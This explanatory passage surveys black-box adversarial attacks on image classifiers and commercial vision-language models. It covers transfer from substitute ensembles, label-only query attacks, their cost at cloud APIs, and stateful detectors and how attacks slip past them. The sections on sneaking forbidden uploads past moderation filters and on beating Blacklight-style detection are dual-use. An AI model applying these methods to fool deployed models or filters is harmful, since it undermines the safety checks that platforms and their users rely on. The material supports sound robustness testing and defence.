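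Averaging the gradients of several substitutes can bring the result closer to the target's gradient. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared vector and a private vector of the same length, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. The cosine between one substitute's gradient and the target's is then 0.50. Averaging two substitutes raises it to 0.58, and averaging four raises it to 0.63. Adding more cannot raise it above 0.71, because the substitutes' gradients don't include the target's private vector.

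Experiments show the same diminishing returns. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack on GPT-4o succeeded about 13% or 16% of the time with one substitute, 41% with two and 45% with four. Adding the second substitute helped far more than expected from the calculation, perhaps because many images had nearly succeeded with one. Li and colleagues found that M-Attack lost about 40% of its success when they removed the ensemble.

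The choice of substitutes matters as well as the number. Wang and colleagues added two encoders to M-Attack's three CLIP models, one of them from InternVL3-1B, a small public vision-language model. Success on InternVL3-78B, a much larger model from the same family, rose from 43.1% to 66.1%. On the five other public models tested, it rose by only 7 to 12 percentage points. An attacker who can guess a hidden model's family therefore has an advantage. Similarly, in a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, but only 39% to 52% on three others.

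Small steps help because the attacker can recompute the gradient as the image changes, just as in a white-box attack. Increasing M-Attack's steps from 100 to 300 raised its success on Gemini and Claude by roughly ten points. But many steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the substitutes. When Li and colleagues left out the random crops, the altered picture came closest to the target in the substitutes' embeddings but transferred worst. With crops, each step sees a different part of the picture, so a detail that works in only one view is less likely to build up.

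Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of its original class, so it may still succeed if the direction computed on the substitute is somewhat wrong. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class on a model whose boundaries the attacker can't see. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about vision-language models, where the perturbation has to convey the same chosen content to encoders that differ in design and preprocessing.

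### What counts as fooling a model that answers in words

A description, unlike a classifier's label, can be partly right. The studies of M-Attack and PRAF-Attack therefore use a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how similar a description of the altered picture is to a description of the target picture. An attack succeeds if the rating passes a threshold.

Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3. Under the rating instructions that Wang and colleagues print, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean only that the two texts share a general theme. Li and colleagues also checked the descriptions for keywords they had chosen by hand for each target picture. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 95%, while 82% of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% matched at least half, and 13% matched all of them.

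Wang and colleagues used 0.5 and also report what happens at higher thresholds. The table gives PRAF-Attack's success rates.

| Threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 20.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% |

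The right threshold depends on the harm. An attacker who wants to get a banned picture past a filter may only need the model to misidentify the general subject, but one who wants the model to misread a particular detail needs a much closer match.

Unrelated pictures rarely reach even the lenient threshold of 0.5 by chance, since the weakest attack that Wang and colleagues tested almost never succeeded at that threshold on any commercial model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) found that the automatic rating agreed closely with human judgment at the still more lenient threshold of 0.3. At 0.8, the paper's own attack succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-5, 29% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

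Targeted measures can also miss harm. If the model calls the altered picture "blurry" or describes something that is in neither photograph, the attack counts as a failure, even though the model has misread the picture. Some untargeted studies use a much looser test for success. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts a success whenever CLIP's score for the match between picture and caption falls below a reference value. Its success rates of about 67% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5 are not comparable with the targeted ones.

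Results for the same attack also differ between studies. An earlier attack called FOA succeeded 50.7% of the time on Claude 4.6 in Wang and colleagues' tests, but 20% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 28.9%). Sampling error can't explain this gap, but differences in the model version, prompt or threshold might.

### Transfer or HopSkipJump?

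Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train a substitute and then attacked 10,000 digits with it. At 1,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump would have needed ten million queries to attack the same digits. An attacker who uses a public model as the substitute needs no queries before the real attempt.

HopSkipJump gives the attacker direct feedback from the target after every query. An attacker using a substitute doesn't know whether an image works until they try it on the target, and improving the attack on the substitute may not improve it on the target.

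A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a model is robust. A tester who had run only M-Attack on GPT-5.4 would have reported 23.0%, even though PRAF-Attack could reach 60.8% on the same pictures within the same budget. Testers should try several substitutes, including any public model related to the target, and report which ones they used.

HopSkipJump is also hard to use against vision-language models. It requires a consistent yes or no after every query, but these models return written answers whose wording may vary from one query to the next, and a person or a program would have to judge thousands of them. This helps explain why recent attacks on these models rely heavily on transfer.

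Changing a picture before it reaches the model can also weaken transferred examples. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered PRAF-Attack's average success rate on four public vision-language models from 88.6% to 70.1%. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, lowered the rate to 42.7%.

### Using a substitute to guide the search

An attacker who has a substitute and can make some queries to the hidden model can combine the two. When the input has many values, the substitute's gradient can be a much better guess at the true gradient's direction than HopSkipJump's estimate from random probes. For pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, the formula from the section on HopSkipJump implies that a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about 4,300 random probes.

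PARS-OPT, which Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, introduced, uses such guesses without trusting them blindly. Like the earlier Opt attack, it looks for the direction in which the target's boundary is nearest to the original image. Each round has four steps:

1. Combine the current direction with the movement from earlier rounds, to look ahead to where the search is going.
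2. Compute on each substitute how to turn the direction so that the boundary comes closer.
3. Query the target to measure how much each suggested turn changes the distance to its real boundary, and do the same for a combination of random turns.
4. Change the direction according to these measurements.

If a substitute's suggestion has no effect on the target, the measured change is close to zero and the suggestion gets almost no weight. A bad substitute therefore wastes some queries but doesn't misdirect the search.

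Xu and colleagues compared the attack with HopSkipJump on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using Inception-v4 as the target and Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception as the substitutes. The table gives mean L2 distances. ARS-OPT is the same method without substitutes.

| Goal | Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 26.31 | 11.65 |
| | ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 |
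| | PARS-OPT, one substitute | 14.02 | 6.31 | 3.82 |
| | PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 4.41 | 3.05 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJump | 79.00 | 60.90 | 32.95 |
| | ARS-OPT | 65.53 | 46.60 | 24.02 |
| | PARS-OPT, one substitute | 49.37 | 33.88 | 19.94 |
| | PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 43.91 | 28.16 | 17.23 |

In the untargeted case, PARS-OPT with two substitutes got closer to the original image in 2,000 queries than HopSkipJump did in 10,000. Most of this gain comes from the substitutes, since ARS-OPT, which uses none, was no better than HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries. HopSkipJump's mean distances here are much larger than the medians Chen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, but the target model and image size also differ. The fivefold reduction in queries may therefore not carry over to other setups.

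Adding a substitute to HopSkipJump also helps. Xu and colleagues tested SQBA, which combines a substitute's gradient with HopSkipJump's own estimate, and measured a mean distance of 19.03 after 2,000 queries.

As with pure transfer, a substitute helps more when it is related to the target. Against Swin Transformer, PARS-OPT reached a distance of 29.26 after 2,000 queries in an untargeted attack with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as its only substitute. Adding ConViT, a transformer like the target, reduced the distance to 12.73. Unrelated substitutes can also help. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), which describes a forerunner of PARS-OPT, reports attacks on a CLIP model using classifiers trained only on ImageNet, where each added substitute tended to improve the result. In the same kind of test, Xu and colleagues found that two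 ImageNet classifiers reduced the mean distance after 2,000 queries from 47.42 to 18.67.

Substitutes help less in targeted attacks, especially long ones. After 20,000 queries in targeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT had a mean distance of 12.69 without a substitute, while PARS-OPT had 13.67 with one and 12.32 with two. An attacker with that many queries gains more from narrowing the search than from adding a substitute. ARS-OPT reached 7.38 when it drew its random directions from a much smaller space, equivalent to an image of 56 by 56 pixels.

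## What a query attack on a deployed model costs and how it is detected

An attacker without a useful substitute model must get every answer by querying the target. Commercial image-classification services sell these answers cheaply. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision 价格*, a price list from September 2025, lists 1,000 free label requests per customer each month and a price of $1.50 per 1,000 after that. Google Cloud's *Vision AI* listed the same free allowance in October 2026, along with up to $300 in credit for new customers. Amazon charges $1 per 1,000 images for up to a million a month, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*.

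Google Cloud's rate limit is also generous, at 1,800 label requests a minute for each project, the same rate that Chen and colleagues cited for Google in 2019. Packing several pictures into one request doesn't get around the limit, because each picture counts toward it.

| Queries per image | Time at 1,800 a minute | Price at Google | Price at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 seconds | $1.50 | $1 |
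| 10,000 | 5 minutes 33 seconds | $15 | $10 |
| 25,000 | 13 minutes 53 seconds | $37.50 | $25 |

The prices ignore free allowances. The times are minimums, because each query in HopSkipJump's binary searches depends on the answer to the previous one. If each answer takes half a second, 50 rounds of 26 search queries add about 11 minutes.

A tester needs many pictures, while an attacker may need only one. A test of 1,000 pictures with 25,000 queries each takes 25 million queries. On Google's service, where the price falls to $1 per 1,000 queries after the first five million a month, the test costs about $27,500 and takes nearly ten days. On Amazon's, it costs $16,200. The model's owner can avoid this cost by testing an offline copy.

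### An early test on a commercial service

Brendel and colleagues showed in 2017 that a label-only attack could work on a commercial service. They ran the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, an image-recognition company. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the name with the highest score. It succeeded if the model gave a different name or none at all.

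The attack found adversarial examples that looked much like the originals. Most of the perturbations were larger than on public ImageNet networks, though, and some left slightly visible noise. Brendel and colleagues picked the pictures by hand and gave no success rate for the two models, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often.

The Boundary Attack uses an average of 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50. That many queries would take 11 hours and cost about $1,800 at Google's current price. HopSkipJump's 25,000 queries would cost about a fiftieth as much.

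### Searching along rays

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate a direction from tiny probes. RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu introduced in 2020, tests complete directions instead. Each direction assigns a plus or minus sign to every input value, and the attack raises or lowers each value by the same amount according to its sign. FGSM takes the same kind of step but gets the signs from the gradient.

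RayS looks for the list of signs that reaches the decision boundary soonest:

1. Start with a plus sign for every value.
2. Flip all the signs in one block of neighbouring values.
3. Keep the flip if the boundary is now closer, and undo it otherwise.
4. After trying every block, cut the blocks in half and repeat.

The attacker can usually reject a flip with one query, by testing the new direction at the shortest successful distance found so far. If the model still gives the original label, the flip hasn't helped. The attacker runs a binary search to measure the new distance only if the label changes.

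The four-input classifier from the first section has weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and a score of 0.40. The distance to its boundary along the direction given by any list of signs is 0.40 divided by the rate at which the score falls in that direction.

| Block size | Values flipped | Signs tried | Distance to the boundary | Keep the flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (+, +, +, +) | Never reached | |
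| 4 | All | (−, −, −, −) | 0.40 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | (+, +, −, −) | Never reached | No |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | (−, −, +, +) | 0.40 | No |
| 1 | 1 | (+, −, −, −) | Never reached | No |
| 1 | 2 | (−, +, −, −) | 0.133 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | (−, +, +, −) | 0.20 | No |
| 1 | 4 | (−, +, −, +) | 0.10 | Yes |

The search ends with FGSM's signs and the smallest possible L-infinity distance, without estimating a gradient.

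Large pictures have too many possible lists of signs to search at random. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a gradient whose entries all have the same magnitude, about one random list in 66 million has a cosine of 0.1 or more with the gradient. RayS does much better because neighbouring pixels often have gradient entries with the same sign, so flipping the signs in a whole block can improve many values at once. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, prove that the block search approximates FGSM's signs if it makes only small errors in choosing blocks.

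### How far the number of queries has fallen

Liu and colleagues compared HopSkipJump and RayS with two newer attacks. ADBA (2024) tests flips in pairs and avoids measuring most distances exactly. DPAttack, their own method, starts with signs based on the picture's coarse and fine patterns and chooses blocks that follow those signs. The table gives untargeted success rates against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness levels.

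| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success rates in the HopSkipJump column are hard to believe. They barely rise after 200 queries, and the rate at 3,000 queries, which the table leaves out, was 23.0%, higher than at 5,000. Chen and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.017 on ImageNet after 5,000 queries, so well over half of their images would have counted as successes at a budget of 0.05. Poor settings or the use of the L2 version of the attack could explain the difference.

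Chen and colleagues' figures are a fairer baseline. Their median perturbation after 1,000 queries was 0.057, so HopSkipJump needed slightly more than 1,000 queries to succeed on half the images with a limit of 0.05. RayS needed about 200, ADBA about 100 and DPAttack fewer than 50. The images and networks differ, but a roughly twentyfold reduction in queries over seven years seems plausible for untargeted L-infinity attacks.

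Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial labelling services with the same budget of 0.05. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Service | ADBA, success | ADBA, queries | DPAttack, success | DPAttack, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

Google charges three cents for twenty queries. But the perturbation budget is more than three times the 4/255 commonly used on ImageNet, and the attack only has to change the top label. Many of a labelling service's labels overlap, so a change from "dog" to "puppy" could count as a success. These results show that an outsider can cheaply change what the services return, but they don't show that the new answer is badly wrong.

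### Targeted attacks still take thousands of queries

RayS is poorly suited to targeted attacks, because a simple pattern of signs rarely leads to one particular class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of the target class to find a starting direction. It changes such a picture at random, for example by rotating it, cropping it or adding noise, so that each attempt gives a different direction. It then records whether each value in the changed picture is above or below the matching value in the picture under attack, and tests these signs with one query. Once a direction reaches the target class, the attack continues with RayS.

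| Images and budget | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% |
| | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 38.9% |
| | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| | RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

These HopSkipJump results are more credible. Chen and colleagues found a median targeted distance of 0.028 on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries, which is consistent with a success rate of 51.8% at 0.03.

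GuidedRay's advantage on ImageNet is small when it has only one picture of the target class. With 30 such pictures, its success rate after 5,000 queries rises to 77.4%. But a perturbation limit of 0.2 lets every pixel value change by up to 51 brightness levels, so people may easily notice the perturbation. Targeted attacks on large pictures that are inconspicuous and need few queries remain difficult when the attacker sees only the model's labels.

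### Smaller search spaces for L2 attacks

Much of the improvement in L2 distance has come from searching fewer dimensions. QEBA (2020) is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a small set of patterns, such as smooth ones, instead of varying each input value independently. Xu and colleagues used Inception-v4 to compare QEBA with later attacks. The table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks that use no substitute model.

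| Attack | Smaller search space | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2019) | No | 44.53 | 26.31 | 11.65 |
| QEBA (2020) | Yes | 16.54 | 8.08 | 3.66 |
| CGBA-H (2023) | Yes | 15.12 | 7.83 | 4.10 |
| ARS-OPT (2025) | No | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT (2025) | Yes | 25.02 | 10.38 | 3.92 |

QEBA got closer in 4,000 queries than HopSkipJump did in 10,000, and the newer attacks in the table hardly improve on it.

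The formula from the section on HopSkipJump shows why fewer dimensions help. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so 100 probes give a direction whose expected cosine with the gradient is about 0.015. In the space that ARS-OPT uses, equivalent to a picture of 56 by 56 pixels, the cosine is about 0.08. This second cosine is measured against only the part of the gradient inside the smaller space, so the method works if smooth changes can fool the model.

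### What makes an attack more expensive

A strict rate limit can stop a long attack. If a service allowed each customer 100 queries a day, an attack that needed 25,000 queries would take 250 days. But a 20-query attack would still fit into one day, so a limit that once gave good protection may now do little against untargeted attacks.

A more robust model is harder to attack with either few or many queries. In Liu and colleagues' tests against adversarially trained models, the best untargeted attack succeeded on 22.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 50.5% of ImageNet images with 1,000 queries. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of targeted attacks, adversarial training lowered HopSkipJump's success rate after 5,000 queries from 51.8% to 1.2% and GuidedRay's from 81.0% to 5.7%.

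A service can also answer "unknown" when it is unsure. Chen and colleagues thought this might stop HopSkipJump, but an attacker can count "unknown" as a failure and search for the boundary between "unknown" and a wrong label.

Suppose the four-input classifier returns "unknown" when both class probabilities are below 55%, which corresponds to scores between −0.2 and 0.2. An attacker who wants the label B must then lower the score from 0.40 to −0.2 instead of to 0, which raises the required L-infinity change from 0.10 to 0.15. The attack is harder but still possible, and honest customers get no label for some of their borderline pictures.

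Randomised answers disrupt HopSkipJump's binary search, but PopSkipJump largely overcame them in the laboratory. They also make the service inconsistent for everyone else.

### Detecting repeated queries

HopSkipJump sends many nearly identical pictures, which a service can notice if it remembers what it has already received. Blacklight, one of the best-known detectors, compares short fingerprints instead of whole pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe how it works:

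1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes mostly disappear.
2. Divide the picture into short segments and compute a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical segments and almost always different for others.
3. Choose some of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries from all customers.
5. Flag the query if enough hashes match.

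Rounding pixel values makes HopSkipJump's probes easy to detect. Probes around the same boundary point usually differ by much less than one brightness level per value, so most of their segments become identical after rounding. Comparing queries across all accounts also helps, because a detector that examines each account separately can miss an attack spread across several.

Liu and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector on an ImageNet classifier, with an alarm threshold of 25 matching hashes. They allowed each attack 100 queries and counted an attack as failed once Blacklight flagged it. Blacklight detected HopSkipJump on every image, on average at the ninth query, probably still during the first binary search. It also detected RayS and ADBA on every image, RayS at the fifth query and ADBA at the second.

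Attacks that use very few queries sometimes succeed before a detector catches them. In its ordinary form, DPAttack succeeded on 22% of the images, with an average of 11 queries, and Blacklight caught it on the other 78%. Attackers have also defeated several earlier detectors, including Blacklight, by adapting their attacks to them.

False alarms are the other difficulty. A security camera sends long series of similar pictures, and a detector that looks only for similarity may mistake them for an attack. Lee and colleagues therefore use two checks. Their detector first finds groups of similar queries, using secret random numbers in the comparison, and then examines how the model's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which should leave a pattern over time.

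In tests on four attack methods, including HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, the detector caught up to 100% of attacks and raised false alarms in at most 6% of harmless cases. The corresponding figures reported for earlier detectors are 97% and 42%.

Even a 6% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms on a busy service. Suppose the service examines 10,000 series of queries, ten of which are attacks. A detector with these rates would catch all ten but also flag about 600 harmless series, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. A 42% false-alarm rate would produce about 4,200 false alarms. Ordinary traffic may contain fewer harmless series that look like attacks than the test did, but an operator should measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before banning anyone automatically.

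The second check also relies on Lee and colleagues' assumption that the probabilities for harmless video frames are independent of one another, which may not always hold. Consecutive frames often show nearly the same scene, so their probabilities could easily form a pattern of their own.

No detector of this kind can recognise a single transferred example, because the service has received no earlier version to compare it with.

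### When some queries cost more than others

The total number of queries can be a misleading measure of an attack's cost. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out that many security systems treat their labels unequally. For example, a social network may slow down or suspend an account if its filter classifies an upload as forbidden, but does nothing if the filter accepts it.

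An attacker who used HopSkipJump to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter would be flagged many times. The probes start next to the decision boundary, so about half of them get the original label, which here is "forbidden". A run of 5,000 queries would produce roughly 2,500 flagged uploads.

At Google's price for ordinary labels, 5,000 queries cost $7.50. If 2,500 of them were flagged and the network suspended an account after ten flagged uploads, the attacker would need 250 accounts, which would add $250 at $1 each. Faster attacks such as RayS don't entirely avoid flagged uploads, because RayS must get the original label back at least once to reject a flip.

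Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr designed versions of existing attacks that made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but often needed many more queries in total. An attack can therefore get better at evading a moderation system while looking worse in a comparison of total queries. Testers should report flagged and unflagged queries separately.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly rely on simple tricks. A criminal who can fool a phishing detector by cropping or blurring a company's logo has little reason to send the detector thousands of queries. Queries are cheap, but editing the logo is cheaper and takes less skill.

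The sample contained only phishing pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it is better evidence about HopSkipJump than about FGSM. HopSkipJump's results normally lie right next to the decision boundary, where a detector is least certain. If many attackers had used it, some of their pages should have appeared in the sample. However, the evidence covers only one detector, and a careful attacker could move the result further past the boundary.

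Two well-known attacks from 2019 were also the work of security researchers rather than criminals, and neither was label-only. Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected the scores that Proofpoint's email filter wrote into message headers and used them to train a copy of the filter. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's antivirus product rated many malicious files as harmless after they added text from a video game to the files. These cases show that outsiders can exploit deployed models, but also that they use easier methods than label-only attacks when they can find them.

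The best reply to the objection is that attackers change their methods in response to defences. Once a company blocks cropping and blurring, a better-optimised attack becomes more attractive, and public libraries already include HopSkipJump. The drop in the number of queries needed, from thousands to dozens, makes switching easier. This is a reason to test for query attacks, but it doesn't show that they are common now. A company with limited time should fix the simple weaknesses first.

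### Which systems are exposed?

Exposure depends mainly on how many answers an outsider can get and what happens after a suspicious one.

| System | Answers available to an outsider | Exposure to a query attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public image-labelling service | Many, cheap and immediate | High |
| Model on the attacker's own device | Unlimited | High, and the attacker may also be able to extract the weights |
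| Content filter on a social network | Immediate, but forbidden uploads may lead to a ban | Moderate |
| Face recognition at a guarded entrance | Few, since someone has to appear in front of the camera | Low |
| Malware or intrusion detector inside a company | Usually none | Very low |

The risk depends on the consequences of a successful attack as well as on the model's exposure. Someone who makes a public labelling service call a dog a cat may gain nothing, while a single successful attack on a guarded entrance could be serious. Mislabelling matters more if another company uses the service's labels to decide which pictures to publish.

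The last two systems are protected against HopSkipJump because they answer few or no queries from outsiders. That protection disappears if the attacker can buy the same product and query it at home. It also doesn't protect against transfer attacks.
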